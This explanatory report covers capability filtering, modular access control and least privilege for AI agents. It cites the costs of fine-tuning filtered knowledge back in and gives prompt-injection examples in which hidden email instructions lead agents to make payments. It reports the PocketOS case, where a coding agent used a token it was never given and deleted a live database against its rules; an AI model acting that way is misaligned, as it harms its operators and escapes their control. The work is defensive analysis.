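### How filtering can be both durable and cheap to undo

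These findings are compatible, because a method can be harder to undo than the alternatives and still be cheap to undo. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, for someone who already had the data.

A newer method makes the withheld capability even harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as their test subject. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. In a model of about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to undo this, compared with 0.10 million for document filtering alone. That is still only 0.01 per cent of the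 tokens used in pretraining. The model's general performance hardly fell, though it got slightly worse at biology. Classifier errors also do more harm with this method, because the developer may train the model against harmless documents that the classifier mislabelled.

In this experiment, 100,000 tokens undid filtering, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 305 million. The numbers are best compared within each study, because *Deep Ignorance* used larger models and asked them questions about particular facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of such articles quickly, which would improve its predictions long before it had learned many facts.

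Computing power is therefore a weak barrier, and the protection depends more on how hard the missing data is to get. O'Brien and colleagues say the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good material. Really dangerous material could be harder to assemble, since it takes an expert to recognise it. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are in public databases, so withholding them can leave a protein model almost unprotected, even though the same technique can protect a text model fairly well.

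| Who wants the missing capability | What filtering does |
|---|---|
| Someone who can only type requests | Leaves the model little to reveal, unless they supply the facts themselves |
| A company fine-tuning the model for ordinary work | Prevents the capability from returning by accident |
| Someone with the weights and the skill, but no data | Forces them to collect the data, which may be the largest expense |
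| Someone with the weights, the data and the skill | Adds a computing bill of less than $100 in the cases studied |

Maiwald and colleagues add that some people may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. That obstacle is likely to shrink as AI systems get better at writing the code. The need for expertise in biology may remain an obstacle for longer, because it is hard to put together a well-chosen collection of papers without that expertise.

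### Open and closed models

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can easily disable external protections such as content filters. Withholding knowledge during training is one of the few safeguards that stay with every copy of the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

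A developer cannot recall copies of an open model if somebody later publishes the data that was filtered out of its training. Before release, the developer should therefore assume that a well-equipped group can restore what the filter left out, and ask whether the release would still be acceptable. If not, the remaining options are to keep the weights private or to control access to the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for controlling access. When they left out only some families of viruses, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so the models had not been able to work out the missing families from the rest.

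Users of a closed model cannot retrain it to restore the withheld knowledge unless someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model on any data they like. Filtering then adds protection if a user finds wording that gets past the developer's monitoring, because the model has learned less of the withheld material. The user can still supply missing information by pasting in a scientific paper, but the developer can check what users paste. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking.

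The main drawback of filtering a closed model is that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, lose a capability they need. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and trusted customers a complete one. Since most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, they expect a developer could later teach the missing subject to a copy of the filtered model, without training a second model from scratch. Other researchers try to avoid the extra training by confining the subject to a separate set of weights, which the developer can keep or remove.

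## One model with different capabilities for different users

A virologist developing a vaccine needs knowledge that unvetted users should not have, but does not need help with hacking, which a security team might want. Offering only one filtered model and one complete model would not give each of these customers just the capabilities they need. With four sensitive subjects, customers might need any of 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and training a separate model for each would mean paying for pretraining 16 times.

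A developer can avoid this cost by training one model and putting different safeguards around it for different users, as Anthropic does. Researchers are also testing ways to build a single model with capabilities that the developer can switch on and off.

### The same model with different safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Finding such flaws helps defenders repair them but can also help criminals exploit them. Anthropic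 did not plan to release the model to the public, and wanted better safeguards against dangerous outputs before making models of this class widely available.

In June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, both using the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

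Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article comparing the two versions, lists the subjects they look for: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (here, attempts to copy the model). Fable 5 can either refuse a flagged request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in which case the user sees a message about the switch. With this fallback, someone whose harmless question is flagged by mistake can still get an answer from a fairly capable model.

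How much users lose depends on their work. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that at least 95 per cent of early sessions ran without fallback. But according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had been deliberately cautious, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, even when they came from professionals, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research.

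A restriction does more harm when users don't know about it. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the June models that the models would identify requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Willison reported that after an outcry Anthropic apologised and made these requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Users who see the notice can rephrase the question, use another model or apply for more access, but without it they may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can give.

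Anthropic has kept this division in later releases. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it expanded its programme for security professionals to three tiers, so they can apply for the level of access that suits their work.

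Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ mainly in the safeguards around it, so a request that the classifiers miss reaches the full model.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

If a model stored all its knowledge of virology in one known place, the developer could remove that part for strangers and keep it for a virologist. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a place, because the gradient (the changes to the weights that would reduce the error on a batch of text) covers the whole network.

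Gradient routing uses the label on each piece of text to decide which weights that text may change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that confines an unwanted subject to a small reserved part of every layer. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They reserved one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096 in each layer, and treated the articles in three ways:

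- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles passed through the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- The remaining articles changed all the weights, as in ordinary training.

After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero. The model then predicted biology articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1 per cent of the computing. The equivalent figure was 95 per cent on general subjects, a small loss, and 62 per cent on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Filtering only biology articles out of the training data preserved more of these neighbouring subjects (93 per cent), while filtering out the neighbouring subjects as well preserved far less (33 per cent). But zeroing the reserved weights removed slightly more biology than either filter.

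The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

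leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

For data filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage is much lower with reserved weights because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights are good at Spanish, further Spanish text mainly changes those weights, even if that text is unlabelled. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, since Rathi and Radford found that even a low rate of labelling errors made filtering much less effective, but all these models are tiny by current standards.

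The removed knowledge was also hard to restore. An attacker had to fine-tune the Wikipedia model on 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as for the strict filter, to bring it back to the level of an ordinary model. After RMU, the unlearning method, 13 million tokens were enough.

A developer who wants to serve the virologist also needs the complete model to be good at biology. At first, with the reserved weights still on, the Wikipedia model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computing, presumably because so few weights had been free to learn from the biology articles. Letting biology text change some of the shared weights makes the full model more useful but the restricted one less secure. When the team did this and also reserved more neurons, the figure rose from 15 to 70 per cent with the reserved weights on, and from 1 to 12 per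 cent with them off.

### A module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of neurons. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small block beside it for every sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the blocks that are switched on:

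h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the activity entering the layer and h_out is the activity leaving it. E₁ is the large block, or core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module and E₃ is the cybersecurity module, the virologist gets m₂ = 1 and m₃ = 0, while a stranger gets 0 for both.

The label on each batch of training text determines which modules are on and which weights change. In the main experiment with real data, the rules were:

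| Training text | What is switched on | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module every time, and the shared weights half the time |
| General text | The core, plus one random module a fifth of the time | Everything that is switched on |

The shared weights are all those outside the modules, including the attention heads. They learn from some of the virology text because a module performs worse when the shared weights it relies on are weak. Training also switches on a random module during general text, because modules that never see it in training disrupt the model's ordinary work when they are on.

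The developer switches a subject off after training by setting its m to 0 in every layer. The developer can also delete the module's weights before giving someone a copy of the model.

### Measuring the result in computing

Roland and colleagues compare models by their compute ratio. The reference is an ordinary model trained on all the data. For a given subject,

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needs to match the tested model's error ÷ steps it needs to reach its own final error

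Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and its error on virology text after s steps is 30/s^(1/4). It finishes with an error of 30/10 = 3.00. A GRAM model with its virology module switched off has an error of 30/9 = 3.33, which the ordinary model reaches after 9⁴ = 6,561 steps. The compute ratio is therefore 6,561/10,000, or about 0.66.

This doesn't mean that the restricted model has kept two-thirds of its knowledge of virology, because a model that has never seen a virology paper can still predict much of one from what it knows about English and scientific writing. A low ratio is therefore hard to interpret without comparing the restricted model to one trained on data with virology filtered out.

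The first test used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. Filtering required five separate models, one trained on the 44 general topics and four trained on those plus one of the special topics. The table gives average compute ratios, including those for an unlearning method applied after training.

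| | General topics | Special topic kept | Special topics removed | Removed, then fine-tuned to restore them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model came within 0.02 of the five filtered models on every measure. Switching its modules on or off also changed its stories as intended. In one opening, a strange whirring noise outside wakes a character called Samuel. The model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with Samuel seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

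On the same stories, the ratios were 0.88 for topics kept and 0.69 for topics removed when the special topics never changed the shared weights. When they always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Shilov and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Wikipedia model.

### Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. Its general training data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Four further collections, each of 40 million tokens, covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, both at keeping capabilities and at removing them. Roland and colleagues say that fine-tuning on half a million tokens represents an attacker with limited means. This fine-tuning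 mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning method but had much less effect on GRAM.

GRAM needed one-fifth of the computing that filtering did because one GRAM training run replaced five: one for a model with none of the four subjects and four for models with one subject each. The saving would grow with the number of combinations offered. Switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology, although it had never run that way in training, so a single run might provide all 16 combinations. However, the developer has to store a larger model, because each module adds a tenth to the weights in the neuron blocks.

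A simpler method achieved the same saving. The team trained a model on general data alone, froze its weights, and trained a small adapter on each sensitive subject. With complete labels and one subject switched on, these adapters did about as well as GRAM, so the fivefold saving is not in itself a reason to prefer GRAM. But the adapters interfered with one another when several were on, and they depended more than GRAM on complete labels.

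Roland and colleagues tested that dependence by removing half the labels from the training data of a model half the size. Filtering and adapters treated all unlabelled text as general, so the model learned the sensitive subjects from it, and the compute ratio on subjects it was supposed to lack was 0.85. With GRAM, the ratio was 0.60, though general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). The researchers attribute GRAM's lower ratio to absorption but have not confirmed this.

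They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. Larger filtered models fell further behind the ordinary model on the missing subjects but stayed close to it on everything else, and GRAM followed the same pattern. The gap may widen because small models improve on virology papers mainly by learning general English, while larger ones also learn virology itself, which a filtered model can't learn from its other training data.

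The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. The team trained only one model of each type at each of 2 billion and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on the virology it was meant to keep was unexpectedly high. They attribute this to changing how they combined updates from different batches without also reducing how often the model saw virology text.

No one has shown that the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Fine-tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation. Roland and colleagues also measured only prediction error, and did not test whether a model with its virology module off gives a would-be attacker less practical help.

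### Limiting how much of the model a request can use

GRAM has to be part of pretraining, but *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control that a developer can add to a finished model. The control is based on the security principle of least privilege, under which a program receives only the permissions its task needs. In the paper's least-privilege language models, "privilege" means how much of the model's internal computation a request can reach.

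Let g(x) be the privilege given to a request x, and u₀ the average score that the developer requires on some set of tasks. The rule is:

minimise the average of g(x), subject to: average score ≥ u₀

A monitor collects information about the request, an allocator uses that information to choose g, and an enforcer applies the setting inside the model. Everything the model can compute at a low setting must remain available at higher ones.

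Rauba and colleagues contrast this with filters that block bad answers after the full model has produced them. If a harmful answer gets through with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the model can't compute the answer at its current setting, repeating the request shouldn't help.

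The enforcer works on matrices, the tables of weights that turn the numbers entering part of a layer into the numbers leaving it. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The method writes each matrix as a sum of simple matrices of rank 1 and uses only the first g of them. For a two-by-two matrix, with a semicolon between the rows:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

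| Input | Output with both terms (g = 2) | Output with the first term only (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |

At g = 1 the two inputs give the same output, so nothing that depends only on this output can tell them apart. The real matrices have hundreds or thousands of rows. Cutting their rank straight after ordinary training ruins the model, so Rauba and colleagues fine-tune it first, reducing its error at each step both at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank.

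They tested three models with about a billion weights or fewer on puzzles of varying difficulty, such as whether a string of letters contains "aba". Accuracy fell first on the hard examples, while easy ones often needed only a low rank, so an allocator can start with a low g and raise it when the model is unsure of its answer. The table shows results for a Qwen model with half a billion weights on the letter puzzle, averaged over three target accuracies (80, 90 and 95 per cent).

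| How the allocator sets the rank | Accuracy (%) | Average rank used |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest | 100 | 896 |
| Always the lowest | 78 | 56 |
| One fixed rank, chosen on practice examples | 93 | 299 |
| Start low and go up in steps when unsure | 90 | 178 |
| Start low and jump to the highest when unsure | 90 | 353 |

Raising the rank in steps used about a fifth of the full rank but often required running the model several times for one answer. Jumping straight to the highest rank needs at most two runs but used twice as much rank on average.

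This works well for matching computation to difficulty, but it is doubtful as a way to control access. An allocator that raises g whenever the model is unsure would raise it for a hard question about weapons as readily as for one about vaccines. A low setting may also remove little capability. A Llama model with a billion weights still scored at least 96 per cent on all three puzzles at the lowest rank tested, a sixteenth of the maximum.

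A number such as g = 178 also doesn't correspond to any subject. In the two-by-two example, the cut removes the difference between two inputs, whatever that difference represents. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to expect a given rank to match a particular capability. To suppress a subject, they had to search for a combination of layers where lower ranks reduced performance on that subject but not on others. In the small Qwen model, they found combinations that lowered scores on chemistry, or on chemistry and biology together, with little effect on the other subjects tested. Each new subject would need its own search, and a developer could suppress only subjects that the tests measured.

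The best evidence that low rank removes a capability rather than hiding it comes from a bracket-matching puzzle. Rauba and colleagues told a model to refuse to answer and to write a poem about the moon instead. At high rank the model refused, but a simple classifier reading its internal activity could still recover the correct answer. At very low rank the classifier did little better than guessing. This is stronger evidence of removal than a refusal, though it comes from one easy puzzle. They warn that clever prompts or further fine-tuning might still bring suppressed capabilities back.

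### Deciding what to switch on, and for whom

The labels on a GRAM module's training data determine what subject the module covers. Roland and colleagues labelled every paper in the virology collection as virology and every educational web page as general, though some of those pages presumably discuss viruses. Switching off the virology module therefore removes what the model learned mainly from specialist papers and leaves whatever the core learned about viruses from the web. That may be the right place to draw the line, since giving a stranger a school-level explanation of influenza carries little risk, but a developer would have to choose it deliberately.

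Some dangerous skills may not fit in a module. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit security flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A module trained on security papers would hold the specialist knowledge, but the coding skill would stay in the core because ordinary programmers need it. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap this much. Modules, like filtering, therefore work better for a body of facts such as virology than for a skill such as hacking.

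Even with a perfect module, the developer would have to decide who gets access. Before switching on virology for an account, the developer has to check that the applicant is a virologist and that the laboratory exists. Later, it has to check that the same person is still using the account. The module can't distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project, so the developer would still need classifiers or human reviewers to monitor approved users' requests.

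Modules and classifiers therefore suit different decisions. A developer can take time to decide which modules an account may use, based on credentials that are hard to fake, whereas a classifier has to assess each request in moments from wording the user controls. If the account has no virology module, a request that gets past the classifier gains the user much less. Rauba and colleagues' allocator could in principle use both credentials and prompts, but in their experiments it used only the prompt.

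The same controls would let a company secretly limit what some people can learn. Rauba and colleagues mention censorship and discriminatory levels of access as possible misuses. A user can notice a refusal, but a model with a missing module may give a poorer answer instead, as with the hidden restriction that Anthropic withdrew in June. A developer who uses modules should therefore tell users which ones are off and how to apply for access.

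The judgement about users is much easier when a system has one narrow function. The invoice agent needs no knowledge of virology, nuclear physics or hacking, no matter who is using it, so the company could run it with all those modules off. That would prevent a clerk or an intruder from getting dangerous knowledge from it. It would not stop the agent from paying a fraudster, because the core has to keep the skills of reading a bill and filling in a payment form.

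## Least privilege for AI agents

Limiting the invoice agent's permissions can prevent payments that it could still make if only its skills were limited. Computer security uses the principle of least privilege to decide how much a login should allow, and that principle is about fifty years older than today's agents.

### The principle and the confused deputy

In 1974 Jerome Saltzer set out the design principles behind the security of Multics, an early computer system that many people used at once. A year later Saltzer and Schroeder expanded them into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under its principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, 2005). The main reason is to limit the damage from an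 accident or error. For example, a program that prints payslips needs to read the salary records but not change them. If it can only read them, a bug may spoil a payslip but will leave the records intact.

A program can also do harm with permissions it needs. Suppose a company's reporting program has permission to write to a folder that contains both its activity log and the company's billing records. Staff have no access to the folder, but they choose where the program saves each report. If someone chooses the billing file as the destination, the program overwrites it. Norm Hardy called this the confused deputy problem in 1988. The program is a deputy because it acts for other people. It is confused because it has both its own authority and the user's, and has no way to determine which one a request should rely on.

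AI agents are especially prone to using their own permissions on behalf of people who lack them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that an agent may hold its operator's credentials while acting for a user, and that prompt injection lets outsiders make requests too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a company whose agent installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's computers. An employee outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

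Capability tokens can prevent the confusion. Many systems keep an access control list for each file, naming the people and programs that may use it. A capability token is instead an "unforgeable ticket", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, which names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object. (They call it a "capability", a term unrelated to a model's capabilities.) An employee who wanted a report would give the reporting program a token for the output file, and the program would use that token to write the report. The employee has no token for the billing file, so they could not make the program write there.

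The invoice company's accounts system could use tokens in the same way. When a €1,250 bill matches a purchase order, the system could issue a token good for one payment of that amount to the named supplier. A hidden instruction to pay somebody else would then fail, because the agent would have no token for that account. Surapani and colleagues also describe tokens called macaroons, which a holder can restrict before passing them on, for example by adding an expiry time or a permitted recipient. But an issuer can still make a token too broad, and many ordinary access tokens work for anyone who finds them.

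### Counting the permissions an agent does not need

Over-privilege is the difference between two sets:

over-privilege = permissions granted − permissions needed

Suppose the accounts department's logins give the invoice agent eight permissions. The last column shows how much harm each unneeded one could do.

| Permission | Needed? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | 0 |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | 0 |
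| Pay a supplier's account on file | Yes | 0 |
| Pass a bill to a clerk | Yes | 0 |
| Read everyone else's mail | No | 1 |
| Move meetings with outsiders | No | 3 |
| Delete mail permanently | No | 9 |
| Pay any other account | No | At least 9 |

Four of the eight permissions are unneeded, but a simple count treats reading a colleague's mail as no worse than paying a stranger. The weights come from *Ajar* (2026), a method for measuring how much unneeded privilege an agent's defences leave open. It gives a weight of 1 to a reversible read or draft that concerns only the user, 3 to a reversible action that affects a third party, and 9 to an irreversible one that concerns only the user. A payment to a stranger is hard to reverse and also involves a third party, so 9 is a minimum. The measure is

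leakage = weight of the unneeded actions still allowed ÷ weight of all the unneeded actions

If the last permission counts as 9, the total is 22. Closing the other mailboxes would leave leakage at 21/22, or 95 per cent, while blocking payments to other accounts would cut it to 13/22, or 59 per cent, even though each change removes only one of the four unneeded permissions.

A defence that blocked everything would have no leakage but would be useless, so *Ajar* also reports the share of required actions that get through. It separately scores actions that a task permits but doesn't require, such as looking up last month's bill from the same supplier, because blocking these is a nuisance but doesn't stop the work.

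The privileges an agent needs also change from task to task. *SkillScope* (2026) studies "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. One skill analyses a software project, collects information about the computer it runs on and sends a report to an outside address. All of this is legitimate if the user asked for it, but if they wanted only the analysis, sending the report is over-privileged. An action is over-privileged in this sense if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task can be completed without it.

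By the same test, a login with only the four needed permissions is still too broad for any one bill. For every bill, the agent has to read the mailbox and the purchase order. It then pays the bill if it matches the order, or passes it to a clerk if it doesn't. Each bill therefore needs only three of the permissions, and when a bill doesn't match, the unneeded one is the permission to pay.

Excess permissions were common before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of cloud services in which identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed. Such permissions tend to remain in place because their holders rarely use them, so nobody notices them. An agent that inherits them may be more likely to use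 them, because it tries different ways to reach a goal.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to predict

An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, and its developer chooses its permissions from a fixed list. An analyst can read the app's code to find out which function uses the camera and whether the app needs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind of analysis doesn't work for an agent, because the model in effect writes a new program for each request. Inspecting the model's weights therefore cannot show which login it will need.

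In one example, a user asks a browser agent to go to issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and comment that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access the rest of GitLab or anything else open in the browser. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. Clearing the agent's record and working out a new policy from the second request alone is safe but loses the earlier work. If the record is kept, the new policy may depend on text that an outsider put there.

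Some needs become clear only during a task. While summarising issue 745, the agent may find that it depends on another issue and reasonably decide to read that too. A malicious comment telling the agent to open a private file would change its plan in much the same way. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Both are difficult for software to judge.

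*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. Companies give employees permissions by role because nobody could issue new ones for every task. An agent's task, however, arrives as text that software can read, so a company can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The agent then cannot misuse credentials it never receives, however capable it becomes.

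Agents make it simple to issue permissions for each task, but somebody still has to know which ones to issue. Surapani and colleagues observe that a request such as "triage these tickets" specifies a goal but not which records, recipients and actions it covers. The invoice agent is an easy case because its work follows a few known paths. Choosing permissions for a general office assistant is much harder. Researchers are testing several systems that derive permissions from a request and enforce them.

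### Five levels at which to restrict an agent

Access can be too broad in several ways, and Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer can cut it.

| Level | What the designer restricts | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | It has no tool for sending email |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the call | It can use the payment tool only after a bill matches its order |
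| Argument | The details of the call | It can pay only the account on file, and only the amount ordered |
| Data | How much the tool returns | A search returns invoices, with staff's home addresses removed |
| Delegation | What the agent passes on to others | A sub-agent that translates a German bill cannot make payments |

Hiding a tool is the simplest restriction, but it does not limit how an agent uses the tools that remain. An agent that pays invoices needs a payment tool, and a fraudulent payment differs from a proper one only in the account number or the amount, so blocking fraud requires restrictions on the arguments the agent can pass to that tool. For an agent that only summarises documents, restrictions on data matter more, because the main danger is that it reads something confidential and repeats it.

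The delegation level matters because agents often divide up their work. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to sub-agents, which may delegate further. Each transfer can lose a restriction. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message includes a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The sub-agent has valid credentials, so the payment service accepts the order. The service can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

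Time limits apply at every level. A permission that was reasonable at the first step of a long task may be excessive by the fiftieth if the user has changed the instructions or the job is done. An expiry date only partly solves this problem, because an access token may outlast its task or expire before the task is finished.

Tighter limits can block legitimate work or slow it down. If an agent asks for approval too often, people tire of reading the requests and tell it to remember their answer. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend light checks when an agent does low-risk reading, and new approval from a person for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They also think tests of these methods should report wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

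### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

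1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which is for testing, and found that some credentials didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, or unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its work. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token also had authority over everything else in Railway's API. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production volume, which held customers' live data, without asking for confirmation.

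The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased PocketOS's backups, which were in the same volume, leaving a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the event is newly generated text and may not describe what caused the action. The agent's written rules prohibited irreversible commands that nobody had requested, but they did not prevent the deletion.

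On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API ran the deletion immediately. It adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable.

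Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, but that this token covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's website had not made the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. However, these narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, and Abdelwahab mentions no simple token that allows only changes to domains. A token for the right project might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's database, so Crane's complaint seems partly justified.

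The five levels would have helped to different degrees.

| Level | Possible restriction | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | No tool for running commands | Yes, but a coding agent can do little without one |
| Invocation | A separate check on whether the repair required a deletion | Probably, if the check did not depend on the same model |
| Argument | A token that Railway accepts only for changes to domains | Yes |
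| Data | Software that hides tokens in the files the agent reads | Yes, unless the agent found another credential |
| Delegation | Fewer permissions for sub-agents | No, since neither account mentions a sub-agent |

The restriction on arguments is the best of these. The agent sent its request to a general address, and only the contents of the request specified the deletion of a volume. If Railway had checked those contents against the token's purpose, it would have refused the request whatever the agent had guessed, and PocketOS could still have managed its domains.

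Nobody had given the agent this token, so an audit of the logins PocketOS had set up for it would have missed the permission that allowed the damage. When an agent can search files, the "permissions granted" in the formula have to include the permissions of every key it can find.

Railway's main remedy was to make deletion reversible. Its website had long allowed customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API had not. When another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee answered in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as documented. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. This doesn't reduce anyone's permissions, so an agent with a similar token could still delete a database, but the database's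 owner would have two days to notice and restore it.

### How harmless permissions combine

Cutting each permission to the minimum may not be enough, because permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads a confidential file and then sends an email can leak the file, even if the company has good reasons to allow both actions. Surapani and colleagues add that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of these sources reveals on its own.

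A company can also divide the permissions between agents. Suppose the invoice company splits its agent into a reader and a payer. The reader, which cannot pay anyone, opens the mail and writes the details of each bill into a queue. The payer pays the bills in the queue but never sees the mail, so outsiders cannot write to it directly. But an instruction hidden in the mail can make the reader enter a false bill, which the payer then pays. The split adds protection only if the payer also checks each bill against records that the reader cannot change.

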